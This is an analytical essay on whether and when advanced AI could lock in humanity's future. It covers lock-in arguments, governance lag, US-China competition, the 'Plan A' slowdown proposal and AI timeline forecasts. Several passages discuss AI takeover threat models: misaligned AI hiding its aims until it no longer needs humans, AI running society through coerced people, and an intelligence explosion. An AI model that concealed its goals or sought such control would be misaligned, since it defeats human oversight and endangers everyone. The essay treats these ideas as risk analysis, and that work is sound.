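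Hanson and Karnofsky argued about this in the comments on Hanson's *Will tech help totalitarians?* (2021). Hanson maintained that lock-in would need either a government of the whole civilisation or a very large advantage for defenders, so anyone who expects it soon should explain why one of these is likely. He thought it made little difference whether the people involved were digital. Karnofsky answered that locking in some things may do little harm to a society's competitiveness, since modern states have differed enormously in ideology and respect for human rights while remaining roughly competitive with one another. He added that a virtual society could even reset its citizens' minds and keep the results of their research.

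Guive Assadi, in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, gives a reason to be careful with the evidence from modern states. New technology has arrived so quickly in recent centuries that conditions changed before competition could eliminate inefficient practices. If invention slows down, competition may have enough time to do so. Technological maturity would then protect rulers from disruption by new inventions, as MacAskill says, but it would also make it harder for them to keep any value that put them at a disadvantage.

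Assadi uses farming as an example of what competition can do. Early farmers were more malnourished and diseased than hunter-gatherers, but the same land fed more of them, so they tended to win fights over territory. Over thousands of years nearly everyone became a farmer, although most people would probably not have chosen this. Assadi thinks an "evolutionary future", in which competition leads to a world almost nobody would have chosen, is difficult to avoid without a world government, strong coordination between states or a strong defensive advantage. As an illustration, if there is a 50% chance of no world government, a 50% chance of no strong coordination given no world government, and a 50% chance of no strong defensive advantage given neither of the others, the chance that all three are missing is 12.5%. Someone who accepts Assadi's premise can therefore dismiss this future only if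 they are very confident that at least one of the three will come about.

Continued competition might not keep the future open. Karnofsky suggests it could fill the galaxy with the most ambitious, hard-working and aggressive beings, regardless of who won the early rounds. Because we could predict that outcome, the start of such a contest might be a lock-in event under the definition in *AGI and Lock-in*. The future stays open only in Karnofsky's remaining case, true dynamism, which people might have to protect deliberately.

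Hanson is wary of that sort of protection. MacAskill's book proposed that humanity reflect for a long time on its values before doing anything irreversible, and limit competition in the meantime. A central power strong enough to enforce this could also impose its own values, and Hanson expects values to converge much faster under such a power than under competition. MacAskill acknowledges part of the difficulty, which he calls the lock-in paradox because people have to lock in some institutions first to prevent a more thorough lock-in.

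Hanson also doubts that anyone will gain the power to rule the world. He thinks the only convincing route in MacAskill's book is an AI that improves itself so fast that it overtakes everyone else, and he has long been sceptical of that. By 2025 MacAskill was relying on a less extreme scenario, in which very rapid AI progress turns one country's or alliance's small lead into a decisive one. Even if someone did come to rule the world, Hanson notes, the world's rulers would face alien competitors in about a billion years. That rules out "forever" but doesn't affect the claim about millions of years.

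### From feasible to likely

People may never build a permanent institution, even if they can. The best general reason to expect one is that a society that stays open for centuries can still close later, and once truly closed it never reopens. If the chance of entering a permanent state is 0.1% a year, the chance of having avoided it is about 90% after a century, 37% after a thousand years and less than 0.01% after ten thousand. Karnofsky makes the same point without numbers. This argument is a strong reason to expect lock-in eventually, if the yearly chance doesn't fall towards zero, but a weak reason to expect it this century.

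The case for lock-in this century depends on what powerful people will want. MacAskill cites the long history of attempts to stamp out rival beliefs. For example, the crusade against the Cathars, a Christian sect in southern France, killed about 200,000 people between 1209 and 1229. Rulers who expected to live for thousands of years would have a selfish reason to protect their position, and even liberals might want to ensure that fascists could never take power. Finnveden and colleagues add that AGI could speed up social change so much that leaders would need new safeguards just to survive their natural lifespans. Those safeguards might later become permanent.

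MacAskill concludes that events in our lifetimes are reasonably likely to have lasting effects, and expects this century to remove about a third of the variance in how good the future will be. Karnofsky calls lock-in a real possibility but is "far from confident in the thinking here". Even if lock-in were impossible, he would still consider this century hugely important, because it could be people's last chance to shape the handover from a world run by humans to one run by something very different.

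### Are we living at the hinge of history?

The philosopher Derek Parfit wrote that we live during the hinge of history. Expecting AGI to lock in the future soon is one way to reach that conclusion, which some people find too striking to believe. MacAskill himself argued against it in *Are we living at the most influential time in history?* (2019) and again in a book chapter, *Are we living at the hinge of history?* (2020).

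MacAskill measures how influential a time is by how much good a person could expect to do with a given amount of resources, spent directly at that time. This depends on what people know as well as on what is at stake. By this measure, a hunter-gatherer who could have changed the course of history, but had no way of knowing it, did not live at an influential time.

The prior is the probability that our century is the most influential one, before we look at any particular evidence. Civilisation might survive for a trillion years, until the last stars form. If the chance of that is 0.01%, we should expect civilisation to last at least a million centuries on average. Only one of them can be the most influential, so the prior for our century would be 1 in a million, or 1 in 100,000 if we consider only the first tenth of that time.

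To raise the probability of the hinge claim from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10, we would need evidence about 10,000 times more likely to appear if the claim is true than if it is false. This ratio is called a Bayes factor. A medical trial that barely reaches statistical significance has a Bayes factor of around 3. MacAskill thinks the arguments about lock-in should get a Bayes factor far below 10,000, because they are informal and have had few outside critics. People at the birth of Christianity or during the world wars could also have found good reasons to think their time was decisive. If such reasons have a 1% chance of appearing in an ordinary century, the Bayes factor is at most 100, which raises the probability only to about 1 in 1,000. On this view, we are more likely to have made a mistake in our reasoning.

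Ord replied that the prior probability of a century being the decisive one should decline over time, whereas a uniform prior treats our century and one a billion years from now as equally likely. An early lock-in prevents later ones, so the first decisive event is more likely to come in any given early century than in any given late one.

Laplace's rule of succession is a simple way to see how much this matters. If an event has an unknown but constant chance of happening each century and has not happened in n centuries, the rule gives it a probability of 1/(n + 2) in the next one. The table assumes that the century of the first lock-in would also be the most influential century, and applies MacAskill's Bayes factor of 100 to each prior.

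| Prior | Probability before the evidence | Probability after it |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform over 100,000 centuries | 1 in 100,000 | 0.1% |
| Laplace's rule, counting 300,000 years of *Homo sapiens* | 1 in 3,002 | 3% |
| Laplace's rule, counting 10,000 years since farming began | 1 in 102 | 50% |

The evidence is the same in every row, so the result depends almost entirely on the prior. Laplace's rule doesn't settle which prior to use, because someone still has to choose when to start counting, and few people would say that lock-in was as feasible in 8000 BC as it is now. MacAskill's argument is a good reason to distrust an exciting conclusion, but it cannot show that the conclusion is nearly impossible.

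MacAskill also argues from past trends. Most people who care about the distant future would rather that someone in 1600 had passed their money on to us than tried to influence the long run directly, because we know much more. If influence has been growing for centuries, the most influential time may still be ahead. But lock-in would interrupt this trend, because later generations could not use their greater knowledge to change what was already settled. Relying on the trend therefore means assuming that no lock-in is coming soon.

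Planning around AI could be justified even if this isn't the most influential century of all. MacAskill grants that a merely unusual century could be enough, and that even a 0.1% chance of this being the most influential one might justify a lot of work on the risks, given the stakes. A lock-in also wouldn't by itself make this the most influential century. If AI settled the whole future in 2035 and nobody alive knew how to improve the result, we would have the same problem as the hunter-gatherer.

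## What could end people's ability to change course before then?

Most of the mechanisms that could make an arrangement permanent need AGI, so the long-run future probably isn't fixed yet. But people could lose the chance to steer it before any arrangement becomes permanent, as they do in Kokotajlo's three stories. AI might advance faster than institutions can learn to govern it, or close rivals might make any one developer's restraint useless. Societies might come to depend on AI too heavily to change it, and a small group might gain enough power to keep gaining more.

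### Progress faster than politics

Serious laws take years. Suppose AI systems take over AI research, and AI then advances as much each year as it used to in five. A law that needs three years to get from first draft to enforcement would take effect after fifteen years' worth of progress. That would be like governing the AI of December 2026 with a law drafted in December 2011, eleven years before ChatGPT was released.

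Each step of lawmaking depends on the one before. Officials have to notice a problem, gather evidence, agree on a remedy and build an agency that can enforce it. If AI changes a great deal between steps, the evidence describes systems that nobody uses any more.

Safety research could fall behind in the same way. In November 2026, the leaders of the UK's AI Security Institute told the prime minister that nobody knows how to make an AI model reliably act as its developers intend. They added that there is no reliable evidence that current safety techniques can make more capable systems safe (Faisal, 2026, *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight*). In an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Kokotajlo predicts that developers will have to stop several times on the way to superintelligence, and perhaps restart some training with a different design. Some failures will be hard to find,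 because a clever misaligned system would hide them. He thinks even a decade of research by humans alone probably wouldn't be enough.

Faster research could also help. Kokotajlo finds it plausible that a billion aligned, human-level AI researchers, thinking 100 times faster than people, could solve alignment in a few years. AI advisers might speed up politics too. If they halved the time it takes to pass a law, seven and a half years' worth of progress would happen in that time instead of fifteen. But elections, court cases and treaty talks depend on people, who would still think at their usual speed.

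Legislatures could avoid some of the delay by passing laws that take effect automatically once AI reaches a stated level of ability. But they would have to write those laws before anyone had seen the systems they cover. The alternative is to slow the research, which is difficult for anyone with competitors.

### Restraint with rivals close behind

A developer that stops work delays dangerous AI only until somebody else builds it. If the nearest rival is seven months behind and keeps going at the same speed, a one-year pause and a ten-year pause both delay it by seven months.

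Chinese models have lagged American ones by roughly seven months on average since 2023, according to an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that Mahmood (2026) cited in testimony to a House committee. The gap may be smaller for some dangerous abilities. In November 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party published a joint report on Chinese AI. Its foreword, by the committees' Republican chairmen, gives the example of Mythos Preview, an American model that its developer held back from general release as too dangerous. Five months later, the Chinese company Zhipu had a model that could build complete cyber exploits on its own at a comparable level. Zhipu's model has open weights, so anyone can download it, and removing its safeguards costs a few thousand dollars in computing.

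Holding back Mythos Preview therefore kept that ability scarce for about five months, which gave defenders time to fix their software. But nobody can recall a model that people have already downloaded, so it is now too late to keep this ability from criminals.

A rival might slow down if the leader stopped. The chairmen accuse major Chinese developers of using fraudulent accounts to harvest the outputs of American models, and a company that learns by copying will slow down when it has nothing new to copy. Kokotajlo thinks Chinese progress depends so much on American progress that slowing American progress would slow China's too, so he now favours regulating American companies first and then inviting China to match the rules. But The News' *China's open source dominance threatens US AI lead* reports that the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission thinks China's open models let it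 innovate close to the frontier despite its shortage of computing power.

A single company is in a weaker position than a country, because some of its closest rivals are in the same city and would gladly hire its staff. Only a rule that binds all of them changes this. A government may therefore still have the influence that the head of one laboratory loses through competition, if it can regulate the laboratories together.

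### The Collingridge dilemma

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British scholar David Collingridge described a dilemma in governing new technology. While a technology is new, people can change it easily but can't tell which changes it needs. By the time they can tell, "change has become expensive, difficult and time consuming". In one of his examples, a British royal commission in the early 1900s thought the worst problem with cars was the dust they raised from untarred roads. By the time smog and traffic were obvious problems, whole cities relied on driving. Collingridge doubted that better forecasting would help much, and recommended choosing technologies whose mistakes are quick to discover and cheap to correct.

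W. Brian Arthur's *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989) gives one economic reason why change becomes difficult. In its model, buyers arrive in random order and choose between technologies A and B. Some naturally prefer A and others B, but each technology becomes more useful as more people adopt it. Suppose A's fans value it 10 points above B, and each adopter adds 1 point to a technology's value. Once B is more than 10 adopters ahead, even A's fans choose B, and A never recovers. In this model, chance eventually puts one technology far enough ahead that all later buyers choose it, even if the other would have brought more benefit overall.

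This is path dependence in its simplest form. The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis replied that such bad outcomes should be rare, because anyone who sees a much better alternative can profit by organising a switch.

The switch away from fossil fuels has been slow anyway. Gregory Unruh's *Understanding carbon lock-in* (2000) explains how technology and institutions reinforce each other. Electricity companies built bigger power stations, which made electricity cheaper, so people used more of it and regulators approved more power stations. Universities trained engineers for this system, and suppliers and unions defended it. In 2019, Dan Tong and colleagues estimated that the world's existing power stations, factories, vehicles and other fossil-fuel equipment alone would emit about 658 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide if they ran for their usual lifetimes. That was more than the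 world could emit and still have an even chance of limiting warming to 1.5 °C.

Even so, carbon lock-in can be undone. Coal generated about 40% of Britain's electricity in 2012, and the last coal power station closed in September 2024. A tax on carbon made coal more expensive, while gas and wind replaced it. Removing one fuel from one industry took twelve years and came after decades of warnings about the climate.

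AI might be easier to change than coal power in one respect, since companies replace chips after several years and power stations after several decades. But cheap alternatives helped to reduce coal use, and the obvious alternative to AI is human labour. If AI keeps getting cheaper and better, going back to human labour will cost more every year.

The House chairmen fear that American companies are becoming dependent on Chinese open models. They compare the models to network equipment from Huawei and ZTE, which small and rural carriers kept buying after a House committee warned about it in 2012, because it was affordable and it worked. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove it. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports the chairmen's warning that removing Chinese models could also take several years and cost taxpayers billions.

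The companies' own evidence suggests that replacing a Chinese model could take months. According to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026), the delivery company DoorDash had deployed 25 families of Chinese models. DoorDash estimated that replacing one of them, which was part of a larger system, could take six months, but said it could switch away from most of its other uses almost immediately. Finding the models may be harder than replacing them, because customers can't plan to remove a model they don't know is in a product. Anysphere built its Composer 2 coding model on one from China's Moonshot AI, and the public learned this only when an independent developer identified it.

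These estimates are also about dependence on a supplier. The think tank CNAS (2026) argues that such dependence gives the Chinese government leverage, so it may matter a great deal to American officials. But a firm that swaps a Chinese model for an American one relies on AI as much as before. If it has also dismissed the people who used to do the work, changing suppliers won't restore its ability to manage without AI.

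### Lock-in escape velocity

MacAskill's Forethought essay on path dependence describes how a government could turn temporary power into permanent power. Suppose the leaders of a new world government will very probably stay in office for ten years. They use that time to secure the next twenty years, and then use those twenty to secure the next forty. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity". Each secure period gives the leaders time to prepare for a longer one, so they don't need a million-year plan at the start.

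How long a government lasts depends on how its risk of losing power changes over time. In the table, that risk starts at 10% for the first decade.

| How the risk develops | Chance of lasting 70 years | Chance of lasting 10,230 years | Chance of lasting forever |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% in every decade | 48% | Practically zero | Zero |
| 10% in each period, with each period twice as long as the last | 73% | 35% | Zero |
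| The same periods, but the risk halves each time | 83% | 81% | 81% |

Longer periods alone would keep the government in power for a very long time, but it would still fall eventually. To last forever, it also has to keep making itself safer. In the last row, nearly all the danger to the government comes in the first few decades, so opponents who fail to remove it then will probably never get another chance.

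This could put the point of no return well before the technology for permanent rule exists. MacAskill thinks it is probably already possible to reach escape velocity, given how soon AGI may arrive. He suggests that the American founders might turn out to have done so. Their constitution has preserved some of their values for more than 250 years, and those values may last for an extremely long time if the United States builds AGI-enforced institutions on them. But many other constitutions failed, so the survival of this one is weak evidence about anyone's odds today.

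The early steps may look sensible. If fast technological progress makes biological weapons easy to build, surveillance would protect the public from terrorists, but it would also protect rulers from their opponents. MacAskill mentions Russia, Turkey and Belarus among the countries whose leaders have recently extended their power. These examples show that leaders try to entrench themselves, but not that the process can continue indefinitely. Such leaders still depend on soldiers, officials and taxpayers, who can refuse to cooperate. The best time to reverse the process is therefore before AI can do those people's jobs.

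### What could keep the window open?

Takeoff might be slow. AI researchers need chips to run their experiments, and if chips are scarce, even a million brilliant AI systems could spend much of their time waiting for results. New data centres also take time to build. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins and colleagues) found that a data centre's financial returns depend more on how quickly it gets electricity than on energy prices or tax incentives. These delays would give governments more time to act, although better algorithms could get more out of the chips companies already have.

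The same bottlenecks give governments a practical way to control AI. As Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) points out, only a few companies, such as Nvidia and Huawei, can design AI chips, and only a few factories can make them. All of them are in the United States, China or places strongly influenced by one of the two. Officials would have far fewer businesses to inspect if they wanted to limit AI than if they wanted to limit oil.

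Accidents can also restore political will. In the autumn of 2026, an attacker broke into several of South Korea's largest banks, reportedly with a Chinese AI hacking tool. In Britain, the prime minister, Andy Burnham, ordered a rapid review of every department's cyber defences after an attack on the Department for Work and Pensions. He thought the attack's speed and nature suggested that the attackers had used AI. Such responses require people to notice the damage and survive it. If Kokotajlo is right that misaligned AI would hide its aims until it no longer needed to, the worst failures may come without smaller warnings first. The Huawei case is also discouraging, because carriers kept buying the equipment despite an early warning.

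Public opinion might force governments to act, but perhaps not in the way that AI safety researchers want. One reader of AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario about slowing AI down, thought that an angry public was more likely to get a government takeover of the AI companies than a careful agreement with China, and noted that the United States once banned alcohol outright. A takeover would give the president far more influence over AI and might bring about MacAskill's problem of entrenched power sooner.

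### An accord and a compact

In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed an accord with the White House that covers internal controls, audits and board oversight. The accord is voluntary (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

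*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that each company in the accord has now agreed to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December 2026. By 31 January 2027, each should have minimum internal standards in place and aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance. The auditors have no deadline for finishing. If AI research were running at five times its old pace, a year-long audit would report on systems that were five years out of date by the old pace.

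The accord mainly gives influence to company directors and auditors, who might learn of a danger that only a laboratory's staff would otherwise see. The government may learn more too, if the companies share what the auditors find. But the accord gives nobody outside the companies the power to stop a release. It also doesn't bind Zhipu or any other Chinese developer, so it does little to reduce competition.

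Burnham's proposal is more ambitious but less developed. In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), he calls for a "Manchester Compact" on AI, which Britain would try to agree during its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies. The guardrails would require that people can tell when AI is going wrong and step in. Developers would have to be open about risks and report incidents quickly, and independent experts could check how they manage those risks. AI would also have to serve the public good and be kept out of the hands of bad actors. The AI Security Institute is to publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting in Miami.

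If countries made these guardrails binding, governments could intervene and independent researchers would gain access that they now have to ask for. The effect on competition could be large, because both the United States and China belong to the G20. But the compact is still an aim for next year's talks, with no text to sign and no penalty for breaking it.

### Plan A

Kokotajlo and five co-authors published a much more drastic proposal in July 2026. In their scenario, the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes the plan's main measures as slowing research, making AI laboratories more transparent and spreading power across more companies and countries. The AI Futures Project calls the proposal Plan A because it is a recommendation, not a prediction.

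The two governments would first take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, then trace existing chips through sales records and the electricity that large data centres use. Astral Codex Ten, whose author helped with the writing, reports an estimate that the governments could find 98.5% of these existing chips. Nearly all chips would go into data centres that both sides could inspect, so neither would have to trust the other. Companies would keep training AI there, but only up to a limit that the two countries would raise together.

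In the mid-2030s, they would stop at AI about as capable as the best human experts. Companies would keep these systems in guarded data centres and use them to work on alignment. If alignment proved harder than expected, the pause could continue. Kokotajlo also wants the arrangement to be reversible. If the deal broke down, each side would destroy the other's new data centres, so that nobody could race to superintelligence with far more computing power than existed before the deal.

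Plan A would restore the most influence to the American and Chinese governments, because neither could any longer lose control simply because the other was racing. Alignment researchers would gain about a decade, and a student who finished a PhD in 2032 would have eight years left to use it. Ordinary citizens would know much more about what companies were building. But only 8% of Americans would still have jobs by 2036 or 2037, so most would lose the influence that comes from being able to strike. Other countries would have some influence over decisions, but not quite a vote.

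The plan itself would also have people give AI the final say over things like nuclear weapons once they are very sure they have aligned it, perhaps around 2040. Human governments would continue to make ordinary policy. Humans would permanently lose some of their influence, but they would have chosen when to give it up.

The strongest objections concern what happens if the agreement fails. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* compares the growing stock of chips to flammable material in a city trying to keep out a fire. Under Plan A, total computing power grows about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. Plan A estimates that every tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, about five times faster. An explosion that would have taken a year without the deal could take two weeks if the deal collapsed in 2033, and less than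 a day if it collapsed in 2040.

Destroying the new data centres is supposed to prevent this, but Forethought doubts a government would do it. Each country would place its data centres within the other's reach, with American ones in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada. If the United States cheated, China would have to destroy those in Mongolia, knowing the United States would probably destroy its own in Canada. China would also have to destroy factories and robots, which by then would make up most of the physical economy. A leader who hesitated for a few days might be too late. Nuclear deterrence is a poor comparison because it keeps the peace by making both sides afraid to strike, whereas this deal works only if they are willing to.

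Forethought would prefer to limit chips and factories first and let software improve slowly. If that turned out badly, governments could allow more chips later, whereas few would agree to demolish data centres they had already built. But software secrets leak more easily than hardware, and large models that reason in readable text may be safer than smaller ones that don't. Forethought isn't sure which approach is better, but its argument fits Collingridge's advice to start with the choice that is easier to correct.

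Another objection is about who would be in charge. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* argues that the plan covers inspection and mutual threats in detail but has no real procedure for making decisions. Whoever decided when to raise the limit, for example, would have more influence over AI than almost anyone alive. Forethought also worries that the deal would strengthen China. The United States' share of the world's computing power would fall from about 80% before the deal to 35% by 2040, while China's would rise from 8% to 20%.

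*Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* warns that a crude slowdown might use up political support and a developer's lead while the number of chips keeps growing, though it says this would probably still be better than nothing. A very long pause could fail because agreements lapse or because a country develops dangerous AI in secret. Astral Codex Ten notes that the New START nuclear treaty expired in 2026 and that the nuclear agreement with Iran barely lasted two years. It also reports the AI Futures Project's calculation that a country would need somewhat more than a decade to reach dangerous AI with the hidden 1.5% of chips. On these assumptions, Plan A gives people only ten or twenty more years to act.

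The authors put the chance of Plan A, or something like it, at 5–20%. Kokotajlo thinks there would still be roughly a 15% risk of total catastrophe if it happened. That leaves a 4–17% chance that the world adopts such a plan and avoids catastrophe. Preparation could raise the chance that the plan is adopted. The equipment for monitoring data centres would take one or two years to develop, so a president who wanted to make the deal in 2028 would need engineers working on the equipment by 2027.

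## How can the date be estimated from forecasts of AI progress?

Few people forecast the point of no return itself. Most forecasters predict what AI will be able to do, so a planner usually has to start from one of those forecasts and adjust it. The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz comes close to a direct forecast in *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), which calls it unlikely but realistic that humanity will pass that point in 2027.

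To do this, the planner chooses a milestone that people can define and forecast, such as the automation of AI research, and takes a probability distribution for its date. The planner then takes a distribution for the gap between the milestone and the loss of influence, and adds the two:

closing date = milestone date + gap

The gap is positive if people can still change the outcome after the milestone, and negative if they lose that chance before it. The gap differs between actors because their points of no return differ.

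In this invented example, the milestone is equally likely to arrive in 2028, 2031, 2036 or much later. The gap has a 30% chance of being −1 year, a 40% chance of being +1 year and a 30% chance of being +5 years. Each cell shows when the window would close for one combination of arrival date and gap, and how likely that combination is.

| Milestone | Gap of −1 year | Gap of +1 year | Gap of +5 years |
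|---|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 2027 (7.5%) | 2029 (10%) | 2033 (7.5%) |
| 2031 | 2030 (7.5%) | 2032 (10%) | 2036 (7.5%) |
| 2036 | 2035 (7.5%) | 2037 (10%) | 2041 (7.5%) |
| Much later | Much later (7.5%) | Much later (10%) | Much later (7.5%) |

Adding up the cells gives a 25% chance that the window has closed by the end of 2030, 35% by the end of 2032 and 57.5% by the end of 2036. If these were the student's numbers, a thesis finished in 2032 would have about a one-in-three chance of coming too late.

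The chance that the window has closed doesn't reach 50% until the end of 2035, and it passes 50% in 2036. Adding the medians would be quicker, but it gives a date that is too early. The milestone has a 50% chance of arriving by 2031 and the median gap is one year, which add up to 2032.

The table also assumes that the gap does not depend on when the milestone arrives. That is doubtful, because governments would have had less time to prepare for a milestone in 2028 than for one in 2036. Suppose that an arrival in 2028 has a 60% chance of a −1 year gap and a 40% chance of a +1 year gap, while the 2031 row stays the same and the later rows have longer gaps to compensate. The chance that the window has closed by the end of 2030 then rises from 25% to 32.5%, even though the overall distributions of arrival dates and gaps are unchanged.

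### Choosing a milestone

Ideally, the milestone would be easy to forecast and would fall close to the loss of influence, but it is hard to find one that meets both conditions.

Automated AI research is probably the easiest milestone to define. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead, Kokotajlo and colleagues (2026) forecast the arrival of a "superhuman AI researcher", which would come roughly when a company would rather rely on AI alone than have a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. The AI Futures Project, where they work, applies a similar test to an earlier milestone, the "automated coder". A company has one when it would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

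Nobody knows how quickly AI would advance once it can do AI research. Mowshowitz expects superintelligence to follow quickly, since the AI researchers could build better AI. But Wiblin, in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, points out that experiments might still have to wait for chips. Replacing a company's whole staff with AI might only double the speed of research, or it might make research 10 or 20 times faster. The time between automation and lock-in would also be much shorter for a human alignment researcher than for a government.

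Ord uses transformative AI as the deadline, which is meant to leave almost no gap between the milestone and the end of our influence over the outcome. But such a milestone is harder to forecast, because it depends on how AI affects the world as well as on what AI can do in a laboratory.

In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a conversation with the journalist Timothy B. Lee, Cotra proposes self-sufficient AI as a much later milestone. AI systems would reach it when they had enough factories, mines, power plants and robots to keep increasing their numbers without human labour. If a plague killed everyone, these systems could repair their own power stations, dig up quartz and turn it into new chips. Cotra thinks AI would probably need to be self-sufficient before it could drive humanity extinct, since until then it would depend on people to keep it running.

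Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI will more likely than not arrive within 10 years. Lee gives it less than a 10% chance within 20 years. His median is 50 years, and he puts the chance that it never happens at 10% or 20%. Much of their disagreement is about robots. Lee thinks robot hands are nowhere near as good as human ones and that robots break down too often to be economical. Six years ago he saw delivery robots, simple boxes on wheels, that seemed ready to spread widely, and they still haven't. Cotra thinks robots are limited more by their intelligence than by their hardware, and AI companies are already working on intelligence.

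They also disagree about tacit knowledge. Lee thinks that if every semiconductor worker vanished but the machines and textbooks survived, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories. Thousands of people in Taiwan know which settings a particular machine needs, and much of that isn't written down. Cotra replies that companies will have trained AI on these tasks by then, because chip factories can't keep up with demand and automating them would be profitable. AI might also learn well enough to work out the rest by trial and error.

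People may have less time to act than the 50 years in Lee's forecast, because he thinks an AI could in theory run a whole society a decade or more before robots could replace people. It would do this by giving instructions to humans who wore cameras and earpieces. Lee thinks this would take tens of millions of people, and he hopes they wouldn't put up with it. Cotra would like someone to estimate how many people AI needs today, which she guesses is also tens of millions, and to track the number as it falls. Once it is down to thousands or hundreds, an AI could take over with the help of a few people it had coerced or won over. Anyone who uses self-sufficiency as the milestone should therefore expect a negative gap, with outcomes locked in before the milestone, perhaps by many years.

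### From a trend to a date

Forecasters often estimate when a milestone will be reached by extending a trend to a threshold. In August 2026, the AI Futures Project described a simple method of doing this for the automated coder. The method uses "uplift", meaning how many times as fast programmers work with AI as without it. An uplift of 1 means AI makes no difference, so the method assumes that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially.

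Kokotajlo's median estimates were that uplift stood at 2, that uplift minus 1 was doubling every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. Uplift minus 1 would therefore have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂(19), or about 4.2, doublings. At five months each, they would take about 21 months, which gives a date of May 2028.

| Uplift in August 2026 | Doubling time | Date of automated coder |
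|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 months | May 2028 |
| 2 | 3.5 months | November 2027 |
| 4 | 5 months | September 2027 |
| 1.04 | 5 months | April 2030 |

Anthropic's staff reported an average uplift of 4 in an April survey, and the doubling time of 3.5 months comes from a series of such surveys. Kokotajlo treats an uplift of 1.04 as roughly a lower bound, based on a study by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. These two estimates of how much AI helps programmers today still lead to dates less than three years apart, because exponential growth soon makes up for a low starting value.

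The result therefore depends more on whether the trend lasts. Wiblin warns that coding is only one part of AI research, and that it makes up less of researchers' work as AI takes it over. Some of the remaining work is messy and takes months, and AI could lag on it for many years.

The AI Futures Project also extrapolated AI companies' revenue and the length of the software tasks that AI can complete. All three methods gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo somewhat more confident. That seems fair, but the same few people chose the parameters for all three, and they acknowledge that their existing views may have subconsciously biased those choices.

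### The forecasts in late 2026

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, has argued that AI research will probably be automated by the end of 2028. Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours whom Qureshi interviewed, thinks many people at the leading companies agree with Clark. Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research gave somewhat later dates in a reply to Ord's essay on broad timelines.

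The Forecasting Research Institute polled AI experts and superforecasters (people with excellent records of predicting world events) for *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026). Forbes Australia's *'Sock puppets'* (November 2026) quotes Christiano on the risk of AI takeover over the next three years, and Mowshowitz reports that Christiano also thinks a takeover is possible within 6–12 months.

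| Forecaster | What has to happen | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues, including Kokotajlo (November 2026) | A company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human team without AI | Likely in 2027, without a deliberate slowdown |
| The same | AI is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028, without a deliberate slowdown |
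| Mowshowitz (November 2026) | A superhuman AI researcher, as in the first row | Somewhat under 50% in 2027 |
| Clark (2026) | AI research and development is automated | 60% by the end of 2028 |
| Greenblatt (2026) | AI research and development is fully automated | About 25% within 2.5 years and 50% within 5 |
| Ord (March 2026) | AI could take over the world if misaligned, and is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress | Median 2038, with an 80% interval from 3 to 100 years |
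| Forecasting Research Institute panel (April–May 2026) | AI beats 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | Median 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, assuming it happens this century |
| Christiano (November 2026) | AI takeover | "High risk" within three years |

Some of these forecasts are compatible. AI research could be automated in 2028 and AI could still take until 2038 to transform the world, if progress in between were as slow as Wiblin thinks it might be. But the panel forecast nearly the same thing as Lifland and colleagues, and their dates are about twenty years apart. Lifland and colleagues even used the stricter standard, since they require AI to beat the top experts.

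Their forecasts also assume that progress goes as fast as is technically feasible. A planner using them has to allow for the chance that governments or companies slow AI down. If there is a 50% chance of reaching a milestone by the end of 2027 without a slowdown, and a 20% chance of a slowdown that would certainly delay it beyond then, the overall chance of reaching it by then is 80% of 50%, or 40%.

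### Has AI begun to speed up AI research?

Lifland and colleagues changed their forecasts in November largely because of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewing about fifteen employees and examining internal data. They estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as they had between March 2024 and October 2025.

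Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's scores on an index combining many tests of AI ability had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from every developer lowered the estimate to 1.4. A milestone four years away at the old pace would be two years away at double the pace and nearly three at 1.4 times the pace.

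METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the acceleration, and found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent more of it over the next year. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check how METR weighed it.

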